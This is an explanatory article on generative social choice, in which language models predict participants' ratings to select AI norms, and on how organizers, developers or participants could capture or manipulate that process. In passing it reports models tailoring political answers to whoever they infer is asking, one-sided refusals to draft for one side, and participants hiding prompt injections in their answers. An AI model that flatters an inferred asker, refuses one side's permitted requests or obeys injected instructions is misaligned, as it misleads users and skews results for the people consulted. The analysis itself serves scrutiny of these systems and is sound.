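# Capture and manipulation of language models that extrapolate public input on AI norms

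## How a language model turns public input into winning norms

Companies that build AI systems have to decide how those systems should behave, including what a chatbot may refuse to do, what it may remember about its users, and how far it should adapt to their tastes. Some have begun to ask the public. OpenAI has funded experiments through a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI, and Meta has tried participatory processes. These consultations produce a handful of norms, which are plain-language rules for how an AI system should act, and a claim that the participants support them.

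In several recent designs, after participants answer questions, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives) writes candidate norms and predicts how each participant would rate them. These predictions take the place of votes. The organizer, which runs the consultation, chooses the questions, the model, the prompts that instruct it and the rule that selects the winning norms. The model together with its prompts and settings is the extrapolator, since it extends what people wrote to statements they never rated.

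### Why the questions are open

A poll would be cheaper and much easier to check than a language model, but somebody must write the options beforehand. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, so nobody could vote for anything in between, however popular. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, add that people hardly think in multiple-choice form, and recall an old complaint from sociology that public opinion is partly an artifact of how pollsters frame their questions. This complaint presumably applies more strongly to AI norms, where few people have a settled view and nobody has yet worked out what the sensible options are.

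The pilot that Fish and colleagues ran for OpenAI's program illustrates the alternative. In November 2023 they recruited 100 US residents through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, and asked them how far chatbots should personalize their answers. The participants read some background, judged three scenarios and then answered four questions in their own words about the trade-offs of personalization, the rules they would like to see and the arguments for and against those rules. They also rated six example statements. One of the resulting norms was that chatbots should give users control over how much answers are personalized and over the data they supply.

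Short essays have to be converted into something like votes before they can determine which norms win. On Polis and Remesh, two online consultation platforms, participants submit short statements and rate one another's, and software then looks for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. The winners can only be statements that somebody submitted. A language model removes that restriction, since it can write a new statement and estimate how everyone would rate it without asking them. Revel and Pénigaud would use the results to guide public discussion, but they consider it dangerously misguided to let them settle binding decisions.

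### Two queries and a greedy rule

Fish and colleagues call their method generative social choice, after social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. They first prove that a procedure built on a model's answers represents people fairly if the model answers certain requests perfectly. They then measure how close a real model comes to doing so.

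Suppose *n* people take part in a consultation that must return a slate of *k* statements. Let U be the set of all well-formed statements on the topic, which may be infinite. Participant *i* would give each statement α in U some rating, uᵢ(α). Nobody can list U or collect all the ratings, so the procedure accesses statements and ratings through two kinds of request.

A discriminative query, DISC(*i*, α), is a request to predict one participant's rating of one statement. An ideal model returns uᵢ(α) exactly.

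A generative query, GEN(S, *r*), is a request to write a statement that a group S would rate highly. The number *r* fixes what "highly" means: the query returns the statement whose *r*-th best rating within S is as high as possible. In symbols,

GEN(S, r) = argmax over α in U of max₍ᵣ₎ { uᵢ(α) : i in S },

where max₍ᵣ₎ picks out the *r*-th largest number in a set. If *r* equals the size of S, the query looks for a lowest common denominator, because only the least satisfied member matters. If *r* is 1, it will happily delight one person and annoy everybody else.

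The procedure first calculates *r*, the number of people each place on the slate ought to represent, as *n*/*k* with some rounding. It requests the statement whose *r*-th highest rating among all participants is as high as possible and puts it on the slate. It then uses discriminative queries to identify the *r* people who like that statement most and sets them aside as represented. It repeats these steps with the remaining people until the slate is full. Setting aside the people already represented stops a majority from taking every place.

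Real models need extra context and instructions. For the discriminative query, Fish and colleagues show the model a participant's answers, ratings of some example statements, and reasons for those ratings. They instruct it to act as a text-completion tool that predicts the participant's next answer. They then average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of taking the most likely one. Averaging also makes ties rarer.

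The generative query was harder to get right. When the model received the whole task in one prompt, its statements barely responded to *r*. In an earlier version with GPT-4, the output also changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the participants, and it tended to be bland for large groups. The method therefore splits the task into steps. The model summarizes each participant's answers and scores every participant on 50 points drawn at random from those summaries. A clustering algorithm uses the scores to find groups of like-minded people, and the model writes a statement for each group. Discriminative queries then pick the best statement from the resulting pool. The predicted ratings determine both which statement wins a round and which participants leave after it, so an error in the ratings can affect both.

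Scale also limits the method, because a prompt that describes every participant grows with their number and a model can take in only so much text. Fish and colleagues prove that if opinions can follow any pattern, a procedure that looks at no more than an eighth of the participants at a time needs a number of generative queries that grows exponentially with the number of participants. The proof relies on contrived patterns of opinion. If the complexity of opinions is bounded, meaning they have a finite VC dimension (a measure from learning theory of how many different ways statements can divide a population), a random sample of participants is enough with high probability. The required sample size does not depend on the total number of participants, so the method could be used for a whole country.

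### What the procedure guarantees

The fairness condition that Fish and colleagues prove is balanced justified representation, or BJR. A slate W satisfies it if there is an assignment ω of participants to statements in W, with each statement receiving *n*/*k* people (rounded up or down), such that no group S, statement α in U and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
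- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement and all its members rate some other statement at or above a given level, at least one member must rate their own assigned statement at or above that level too.

The proof starts with a group S of at least *n*/*k* people who would all rate some statement α at θ or better. The procedure sets everybody aside over *k* rounds, so there is a first round in which it removes members of S. At the start of that round, all of S is still present and α is still available, so the statement the query returns must have an *r*-th best rating of at least θ. Everyone removed in that round rates that statement at θ or better. At least one of them belongs to S, so the group has no complaint.

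Balanced justified representation (BJR) rules out some lopsided slates that an older condition, justified representation, allows. Suppose three people are choosing three statements. Two of them approve only of α and α′, and the third approves only of β and β′. Justified representation accepts the slate α, β, β′ because it includes a statement each person approves of, even though two of the three places go to statements that only one person supports. Under BJR, each statement must represent exactly one person, so one of the two people who support α and α′ is assigned β or β′ and can demand α′ instead.

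BJR is still a limited guarantee. It offers nothing to a group smaller than *n*/*k*, and even a large group has no valid complaint if one of its members is satisfied. It also depends on perfect answers to the queries, as Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) point out in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel under the same main title. They prove a weaker guarantee for a revised procedure. If every predicted rating lies within a fixed distance of the true one, and the written statements are not too far from the best possible, the slate remains approximately fair. Only a group somewhat larger than *n*/*k*, with a preference stronger than some margin, can still have a complaint, and these allowances grow with the errors.

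### Six people and three norms

In a simplified example, the model can write only three statements, A, B and C, each a norm about chatbots. It correctly predicts that six people would rate them as follows, from 0 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Participant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| p2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| p3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| p4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| p5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| p6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The slate has two places, so each must represent three people, and each round selects the norm with the highest third-best rating. A's three best ratings are 6, 6 and 5, so it scores 5. B's are 5, 4 and 4, and C's are 6, 5 and 4, so both score 4. A wins the first place, and p1, p2 and p3 leave. Only three people remain, so each norm's third-best rating is now its lowest, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. C takes the second place.

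B is left off the slate even though it has the highest total, 23 points against 21 for A and 19 for C, and five of the six people rate it at 4 or more. The procedure instead gives each half of the group a statement it likes a lot. The slate satisfies BJR because only p4 rates B above the statement that represents them (5 against 4), and a violation would require at least three such people.

### The Habermas Machine

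The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024, also uses predictions in place of votes, but it looks for a single statement that a group can share. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist of communication and consensus. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph of opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many candidate statements, for instance 32. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank all the candidates. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The developers used the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. The participants receive the winner or a few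 of the leading candidates, rank what they receive and write critiques, and the machine runs again with the critiques as further input.

Tessler and colleagues call this a simulated election, and it seems to matter more than the drafting. When they removed parts of the system, they found that the predicted rankings and their aggregation contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. Their reward model, built on the small and by then dated Chinchilla, also did better than a large off-the-shelf model, mainly because they had trained it on rankings from earlier participants. The experiments covered groups of up to five, so they provide no evidence about consultations with hundreds of people.

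A rule based on rankings ignores how strongly people feel. Tessler and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a rule that weighs intensities against one another invites people to overstate theirs. Ignoring intensity can also change the result. The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. Among the six people above, A ties with both B and C, three to three, and B beats C by four to two. A and B therefore tie for first, and a tie-break has to decide between them. C loses, although it had a secure place on the two-statement slate.

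### How well the predictions matched real ratings

The most detailed test of the discriminative query comes from a second pilot by Fish and colleagues, conducted in 2024 on the topic of abortion. They surveyed 100 US residents, selected to mirror the population by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election. Each participant answered four background questions, summarized their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements for how well each captured their view. Participants used a seven-level scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") and explained each rating. The researchers then hid one rating at a time and had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict it from the rest, for a total of 500 predictions.

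The predictions were off by 0.93 of a level on average. The greedy rule depends more on the order of the ratings than on their exact size, so the researchers also took pairs of predictions whose true ratings differed and checked whether the higher prediction matched the higher rating. GPT-4o ordered 86.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was similar when both ratings concerned the same statement (83.3%) or came from the same participant (87.4%), so the model had not merely learned which statements are popular or which participants give high ratings. It rarely ordered a pair wrongly when the true ratings were more than one level apart.

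These are good results for a model that is old by the standards of 2026, and a newer one may well do better, but the test conditions were favorable. GPT-4o had each participant's four other ratings, with reasons, and an organizer who collects only free text has less to go on. The example statements took five distinct positions, whereas the candidates in a real run can be very similar. Three of the five statements on the final abortion slate were almost interchangeable defenses of legal abortion, and the model made most of its mistakes on close calls. Americans have also argued about abortion in print for decades, but they have written much less about chatbot memory.

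An average error also doesn't show how large individual errors can be or whether they cancel out, and both matter for fairness. The approximate guarantee of Boehmer and colleagues requires a limit on each individual error, which an average doesn't provide. Random errors will often cancel out over a hundred people, but errors that consistently favor some viewpoints will not, and a model could have a mean error of 0.93 with either kind.

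The finished slates did well when new samples of 100 people rated them. On chatbot personalization, 75% felt that the statement representing them captured their opinion "perfectly" and another 18% "mostly". Those ratings are high, but four of the five statements stressed privacy, which few people oppose. The abortion pilot was a harder test because it compared the greedy procedure's slate with one that GPT-4o wrote in a single pass from all the responses. At every rating level, at least as many people rated their assigned statement that high or higher with the greedy procedure's slate as with GPT-4o's. The researchers also looked for groups that could complain under BJR. They report a coalition of five people against their own slate and coalitions of nine against GPT-4o's, while a breach would have taken twenty.

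### Where someone can intervene

All of this assumes an organizer who wants an accurate answer. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers people who want a particular answer. He defines manipulation as any action that alters a society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. This deliberately broad definition covers both ballot-rigging and teaching ethics, so manipulation in this sense need not be wrong. His examples come mostly from politics, since few AI systems yet take their values from a public. He describes possible forms of manipulation but does not measure how often they occur.

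According to Baum, any procedure for turning public input into norms depends on three decisions: who counts (standing), how to find out what each of them values (measurement), and how to combine the findings (aggregation). Someone has to make these decisions before the participants can have a collective view, and because the decisions determine that view, it would be circular to use it to justify them. Several designs may be defensible, so a designer can work out which one produces the result they favor and then defend it on principle. Baum distinguishes manipulation of the design from manipulation of the implementation, in which someone influences the inputs while the rules stay fixed.

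Standing looks the most familiar. Fish and colleagues balanced their chatbot sample by age, gender and race and their abortion sample by gender and past vote, and either choice could shift a result. In the abortion pilot they also threw out submissions that looked machine-written or careless, and a team member who could not see the answers chose the final hundred from the rest. A less scrupulous organizer could discard inconvenient opinions at that step. Even after the rules are fixed, an outsider can discourage some people from taking part or mobilize others.

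Most of what is new falls under measurement. Baum's example is a survey full of loaded questions, and he also includes restricting the options people can choose from. With a language model, measurement also covers the choice of model, the wording of the prompts, the summaries that stand in for people's answers and the pool of candidate statements. Tessler and colleagues compare the predicted ranking to voting and aggregation to counting the votes. In that sense, whoever shapes the predictions is filling in other people's ballots, which is one reason Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the result in high-stakes cases. Participants can also manipulate measurement by wording an answer to move the outcome instead of reporting their view accurately (strategic wording), or by hiding an instruction to the model in it (prompt injection).

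The number of statements an organizer asks for can change which norm wins, even if nobody changes their mind and the model makes no mistake. If the organizer of the six-person consultation asks for one statement instead of two, the greedy rule picks the norm with the best sixth-highest rating. This rating is 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so B wins, although it was not on the slate of two. Baum lists no way to manipulate aggregation while the system is in use, because he counts tampering with the tally as a change to the design.

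Capture is narrower than manipulation. It means that an organizer, a developer or some third party controls the extrapolator so that the results favor what that party wants. A participant who slants an answer manipulates the consultation but does not capture it. Baum divides the people who might interfere with a design into authorized designers and unauthorized outsiders, such as hackers. The developer of a commercial model doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the organizer chose to use the model but the participants gave the company no mandate. If the norms concern chatbots, the company may also have a direct interest in which norms win.

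## Choosing the model: political and value leanings in predicted approval

An organizer has to choose a model before asking for predictions, and this choice may already favor one side. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models give left-leaning answers to political questions, but this doesn't imply that an extrapolator will favor left-leaning norms. The opinions a model gives when asked for its view, its accuracy in predicting people of different views, and the slant of the statements it writes are separate properties. Discriminative queries depend on the model's accuracy and generative queries on the statements it writes, and neither asks for the model's own view.

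A questionnaire result gives an organizer a reason to check a model's predictions and drafts, but it can't replace checking them. A pollster who votes for the left can forecast conservative votes well, and a speechwriter can write for a party she would never join. A model that declined every political question could still mispredict farmers' views, because farmers wrote little of its training text.

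### The opinions models give

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to Pew Research polls with Americans' answers, and found that leading models resembled educated liberals more than the general public. Later work mostly repeats the finding with newer models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put 46 questions from a 2022 US survey to a range of models and placed the models on the same scale as real voters. Strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model fell on the Democratic side, with xAI's Grok models the most conservative. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches German voters to parties, and found a bias toward left-leaning parties that was strongest in larger models.

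Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, reproduced the lean but concluded that a standard questionnaire partly measures how a model adjusts its answers to suit whoever it thinks is asking. They gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of 1,540 Pew questions. They then repeated the 500 most partisan questions with an added sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. They also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker stated no identity, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time.

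Models' scores on these questionnaires can also change with the language, instructions and answer format. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found this for eight models across 300 versions of the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that there is no particular reason to treat the center of such a quiz as neutral, and that a multiple-choice answer may not predict what a model writes in response to an open question. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also raises the second objection.

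The lean holds up against some of these objections. When the researchers averaged over versions of the Political Compass Test, most of the eight models still came out on the libertarian left. Törnberg and Schimmel call the baseline lean real, since it appears on all three questionnaires and a preamble from a neutral academic hardly changed it. It seems best to treat the lean as a tendency under ordinary prompts that a few words can reverse. This sensitivity may be useful in an extrapolator, because a discriminative query concerns one particular participant and the organizer wants the model to adjust to the person described, although the wording of the description then matters a great deal. It is still unclear whether the model adjusts by the right amount.

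### Accuracy for people of different views

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports one of the closest tests to a consultation. It used data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programs. The researchers further trained six models on data from half of the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from each person's demographic profile and stated ideology. The best model, LLaMA-2, got 77% of the choices right, and several others got about 70%. All six predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and college graduates more accurately than everyone else. The sample contained more liberals, but the researchers equalized the groups before making this comparison.

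These models are small and old. Their lower accuracy for conservatives doesn't by itself show that they err in one direction, since the wrong guesses might be evenly spread. Evenly spread errors can still hurt a group under the greedy rule, because they tend to make the group look less united than it is.

Other studies found different errors. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well five models predicted votes in the European Parliament. They did best on centrist and liberal groups, and better on the far right than on the far left, which is not what their answers to questionnaires would suggest. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) found that simulated South Korean voters leaned 3 to 5 percentage points too far toward the conservatives when they saw party labels without named candidates.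 Because the errors ran consistently in one direction, the researchers suspect a systematic cause, possibly the party labels. An organizer therefore can't infer the direction of a model's prediction errors from its reputation.

Several US studies report that models misrepresent both parties by exaggerating the differences between them. In *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), models guessing how Democrats and Republicans would fill in a questionnaire on moral values overestimated the gap between the parties, and did so by more than human guessers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes simulated publics that are more polarized than real ones and too uniform within each party. Adding noise to the answers didn't help, but giving the simulated members of a party stable differences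 from one another did.

A model may also fail to identify which questions are divisive. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) ranked survey questions by how far conservatives and liberals differed on them. An untuned model's ranking correlated with the real one at only 0.08. However, the rankings from two random halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35, because conservatives and liberals hardly differed on these questions, which left little for the model to predict.

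None of these tasks is a consultation, though all are related. The model usually started from a label or a short profile, while an extrapolator has paragraphs in the participant's own words and should rely less on stereotypes. How much less presumably depends on how much people write, since someone who answers four open questions in one line each leaves a lot for the model to fill in.

Even with the same model and participants, the organizer can either read the probability the model assigns to each possible answer or ask it to write out percentages. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared these methods on the World Values Survey, an international poll. When three models predicted the opinions of particular groups, the two methods gave different top answers on an average of 37% of the questions. The written percentages matched the spread of human opinion better because the probabilities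 were concentrated on one or two options. Neither method was consistently better at identifying a group's most common answer.

Fish and colleagues use the probabilities. That may well be right for individuals, who each hold a single opinion, but an organizer who asked for written percentages instead could get different ratings from the same essays.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model can score well by accident. When one model wrote out percentages without being told to represent a particular country, Mongolia was the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents spread their answers almost evenly over the options, so evenly spread percentages will match them whether or not the model knows anything about Mongolia.

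### The slant of what models write

Stray and colleagues ran the largest recent test in which people judged models' written answers. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and collected 200 questions from Reddit posts. Five models answered them with minimal instructions. The 7,434 US participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

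| Default answers from | Liberal side | Conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Four of the five models lean liberal. Grok is nearly balanced, but it is less popular with liberals than the other models are. On a few issues, including school vouchers, most of the models pleased conservatives more than liberals. Stray and colleagues also found that many issues fit poorly on a single liberal–conservative axis. Norms for chatbots may fit even worse, so a model's partisan lean is only a rough guide to how it would treat them.

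When Stray and colleagues instructed GPT 5.4 to argue from one side's perspective, conservatives gave its conservative answers 0.74 and liberals gave its liberal answers 0.75. GPT 5.4 had the widest default gap of the models, but it wrote about equally well for either side when instructed to. When the instructions called for a paragraph from each side, the scores were 0.68 from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals. A generative query also specifies whom to write for, so an organizer can learn rather little from a model's default slant about how well it will draft for a particular group. The model may still lose minority views earlier, when it summarizes what people wrote.

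Developers run their own tests of written answers. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic sent six models 1,350 pairs of requests, with the two requests in each pair taking opposing sides on the same topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both requests received equally helpful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*.

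OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics to test its models for political bias. The wording ranged from liberal and emotional to conservative and emotional, and GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias. OpenAI reported bias scores about 30% lower for GPT-5 than for earlier models. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is of little use for a consultation on contested questions. Emotional wording brought out more bias, and strongly worded liberal prompts brought out the most. People who feel strongly about a norm will probably use emotional wording too.

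There is reason to be suspicious when a company grades its own product, and Stray and colleagues criticize developers' tests for being opaque and leaving out human judges. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, which partly addresses the concern about opacity. It also had GPT-5 regrade a sample, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they disagreed most over Llama 4 because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a neutral-sounding reply that avoided the request. The ratings by Stray and colleagues' participants provide more independent support. GPT and Llama also show the widest gaps in those ratings, though most of the models are later versions than the ones Anthropic tested.

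One-sided refusals are a cruder kind of slant. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), models analyzed pairs of legally equivalent conflicts that differed only in the countries involved. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for just one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of the pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. An extrapolator that refused to draft a norm for one side would remove that candidate norm before anyone could rate it.

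Neither company's test measures whether a model predicts conservatives' ratings as accurately as liberals'. An organizer could therefore pick the model with the best even-handedness score and still get predictions that are more accurate for one group than the other.

### How a small lean changes the slate

To see the effect of lopsided predictions in the six-person example, suppose the model overrates the moderate norm B by one point for everyone and underrates A by one point. Its predictions are then as follows, with the true ratings in brackets.

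| Participant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 5 (6) | 5 (4) | 1 (1) |
| p2 | 5 (6) | 5 (4) | 1 (1) |
| p3 | 4 (5) | 5 (4) | 2 (2) |
| p4 | 1 (2) | 6 (5) | 4 (4) |
| p5 | 0 (1) | 5 (4) | 6 (6) |
| p6 | 0 (1) | 3 (2) | 5 (5) |

In the first round, the third-best predicted rating is 4 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. B wins, and p4 leaves together with two of the four people whose predicted rating for B is 5. No matter how the procedure breaks that tie, p6 stays, and so does at least one of p1, p2 and p3. Among the three who remain, the lowest predicted rating is then 3 for B, 0 for A and at most 2 for C, so B wins again. Fish and colleagues allow a slate to contain the same statement twice, so the final slate is B and B, whereas accurate predictions gave A and C.

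This slate violates BJR. p1, p2 and p3 form a group large enough to deserve a statement, and all three truly rate A at 5 or more, but they rate B, the only statement on the slate, at 4. Forbidding repeats wouldn't help them, because C would take the second place and they like C even less.

The model in this example would do well on the accuracy tests from the abortion pilot. Its average error is 0.67 levels, against 0.93 for GPT-4o. Within each participant's ratings, it orders 15 of the 18 pairs correctly (83%, close to GPT-4o's 87.4%), ties two and reverses one. A model can therefore have good average accuracy and still lead to a slate that ignores the norm half of the participants like most.

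Random errors of the same size do less damage. If the twelve errors were independent and each equally likely to go up or down, B would win the first round outright only a quarter of the time. The errors cancel only partly because the greedy rule uses one particular rating in each round rather than an average.

The tendency to exaggerate differences between camps would work against B. When the slate has one statement, B wins by only one point, so a model that underrated B by one point for everyone would produce a three-way tie. An organizer with a favorite norm therefore doesn't need to alter any predictions if it can find a model whose errors already favor that norm.

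### Control before the organizer chooses

Even an honest organizer may use a model that someone else has shaped. Gudiño and colleagues observe that no form of ownership prevents this. Some companies, such as OpenAI, keep their models and training data secret, and models that anyone can download still depend on a corporate laboratory, venture capital or, in Falcon's case, the government of Abu Dhabi.

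Developers influence a model first through training. Some of the resulting lean is probably unintended. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research in which a classifier labeled most of the political content in English training data as left-leaning. Developers also steer models on purpose. During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that match chosen character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Peter's *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (2025) recounts that Meta announced its model would accommodate American conservatism more than earlier versions had, which some observers saw as an effort to please the administration. Llama's default answers still pleased liberals more than conservatives in ratings that Stray and colleagues published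 in 2026, so a model's lean can differ from what its developer intended.

A developer can also quickly change a model's behavior after release by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had added its even-handedness guidelines to Claude's system prompt, and said that such prompts can make a substantial difference. That prompt applies to Anthropic's own chat service, and customers who build on Claude can write their own. Anthropic tested Claude with its prompt in place, so an organizer who connects to the model directly can't assume that the model will match the published scores.

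There seems to be no public case of a developer secretly replacing a model to shift its political output, although outsiders would have trouble noticing one. Announced versions do differ, as OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with its predecessors shows. If a developer switched versions partway through a consultation without changing the model's name, the predictions could change even though the organizer's prompts stayed the same.

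Governments can pressure developers. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and Stray and colleagues write that companies responded by using neutrality tests to tune their models. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing is consistent with that link, but Anthropic says it has trained for such traits since early 2024 and has published bias assessments since February 2025, both before the order. Peter mentions reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek follows state censorship guidelines, which is a much blunter form of control.

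These cases show that developers and governments have the means, and sometimes a motive, for capture. None is capture in the strict sense, because nobody is known to have been trying to influence a consultation. A model tuned to satisfy a government's idea of neutrality might also be worse at predicting the views of people who reject that idea, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### When the developer predicts opinion about its own product

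A developer has the most direct stake when the norms concern its own chatbot. The personalization pilot came close to this, because OpenAI funded it and the method relied on GPT-4 early on. The winning statements show no sign of favoritism, since they emphasize privacy and user control, which could restrict a company that wants to personalize its product.

A developer can have a conflict of interest even when it acts in good faith. Developers train models to follow a written description of good conduct, and a model trained this way might overestimate how many people agree with that description. OpenAI's bias test is similarly circular. OpenAI staff wrote reference answers to illustrate the company's standard of objectivity, used them to develop the grading rules, and then had GPT-5 grade GPT-5 by those rules. If the standard is wrong, a good score won't reveal the mistake. In a consultation,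 the equivalent mistake would be to predict that participants approve of whatever the chatbot already does.

The developer would also benefit from some errors more than others. Suppose participants are split over a norm requiring the developer to delete chat histories after a month, and the developer's own model underrates that norm by one point in every prediction. The norm could lose its place on the slate, as A did, and the developer could present the result as the public's choice. Using another company's model would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but other chatbot companies may also want to keep data, and their models may share some of the same leanings.

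## Wording the prompt and describing the participant

Once it has a model, the organizer must write the prompt for each discriminative query, and changes to the prompt can change the predicted ratings. Most experiments on this effect come from survey simulation, in which a model answers a questionnaire in place of a person described by a few demographic facts. The effect is probably smaller in a consultation, where the model also has people's own words.

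### What the prediction prompt contains

Fish and colleagues published the full prompt from their abortion pilot. It opens with an instruction to act as a text-completion tool and a note that a correct guess will save the user time and effort. The participant's free-text answers follow word for word, then the example statements with the participant's ratings and reasons. The prompt ends with the new statement, a question about how far it captures the user's full opinion on abortion, and the seven permitted answers.

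An organizer could alter any of these parts and give a respectable reason for doing so.

| Part of the prompt | A change the organizer could defend | Possible effect on predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ask what the participant would answer after careful reflection | The model may substitute its own idea of a reasonable view |
| Free-text answers | Shorten them to summaries, or add age and party | Qualifications disappear, or predictions move toward the group's typical view |
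| Example ratings | Use fewer, or choose other example statements | The model has less evidence of how strictly the person rates, or none on some subjects |
| Question about the new statement | Ask whether the person would agree with it, not whether it captures their full opinion | Short, vague statements do better |
| Scale | Reverse it, relabel it or remove the midpoint | Some answers gain from their position or label |

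The greedy rule only compares ratings, so, as Fish and colleagues note, stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the slate if the order stays the same. A prompt that makes the model rate every statement half a level higher for every participant is therefore harmless, but one that raises only the ratings of vague statements, or only conservatives' ratings, can change which norms win.

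Studies that vary many choices at once, such as *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025), can't easily show which part of a prompt is responsible for a result. Experiments that change one part at a time are more useful for this.

### Rewording the instruction and the question

Older models were very sensitive to wording. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) changed survey questions in ways that shouldn't affect anybody's answer, and all nine models tested changed their answers significantly. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 questions from the World Values Survey to language models in eight differently worded prompts, and the answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions. Most of the differences were small. On 95.5% of the questions, more than half the answers fell on one option or its neighbors. Both studies asked for the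 model's own answer, which a discriminative query doesn't do.

More recent work on personas (descriptions of a person whose answers the model should imitate) suggests that paraphrasing the instruction matters less. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) tested several ways of telling a model to answer as someone from a given country and found that the choice had only a modest effect on the model's error. The study also built personas from short descriptions of people's attitudes, and the wording of these descriptions mattered mainly in how hedged it was. This is a reason to be careful with summaries, which may turn someone who writes that chatbots should "probably" forget old conversations into a firm supporter of deletion.

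Changing what the question asks seems more consequential than paraphrasing it. When Boehmer and colleagues adapted generative social choice to unstructured comments, they noticed that models tend to rate short, generic statements more favorably. They therefore had GPT-4o give two scores from 1 to 6: *a* for how far the participant would agree with the statement, and *s* for how many of the participant's specific points it includes. The predicted rating is

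a − c · (6 − s)/5,

where *c* determines how much vagueness counts against a statement. Suppose a participant would fully agree with a platitude about safety (*a* = 6, *s* = 1) and almost fully agree with a detailed norm (*a* = 5, *s* = 5). With *c* = 1, the value Boehmer and colleagues used, the platitude wins by 5 to 4.8. With *c* = 2, the detailed norm wins by 4.6 to 4. Either value is defensible, and an organizer who would rather not be bound by detailed norms has a reason to prefer the lower one.

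Boehmer and colleagues also wrote a second prediction prompt to check their results. It has the model summarize the participant's view and list what the statement omits and contradicts before giving a score. They tested both prompts on votes from a real Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, using 51 people who had each voted on at least ten comments by others. With either prompt, the model's average score was higher for comments the person had upvoted than for comments they had downvoted in 84% of cases. The gap between each person's two averages had a correlation of only 0.13 across the two prompts. For eight people, the prompts gave opposite results about which set of comments the person preferred, and each prompt was right about four of them.

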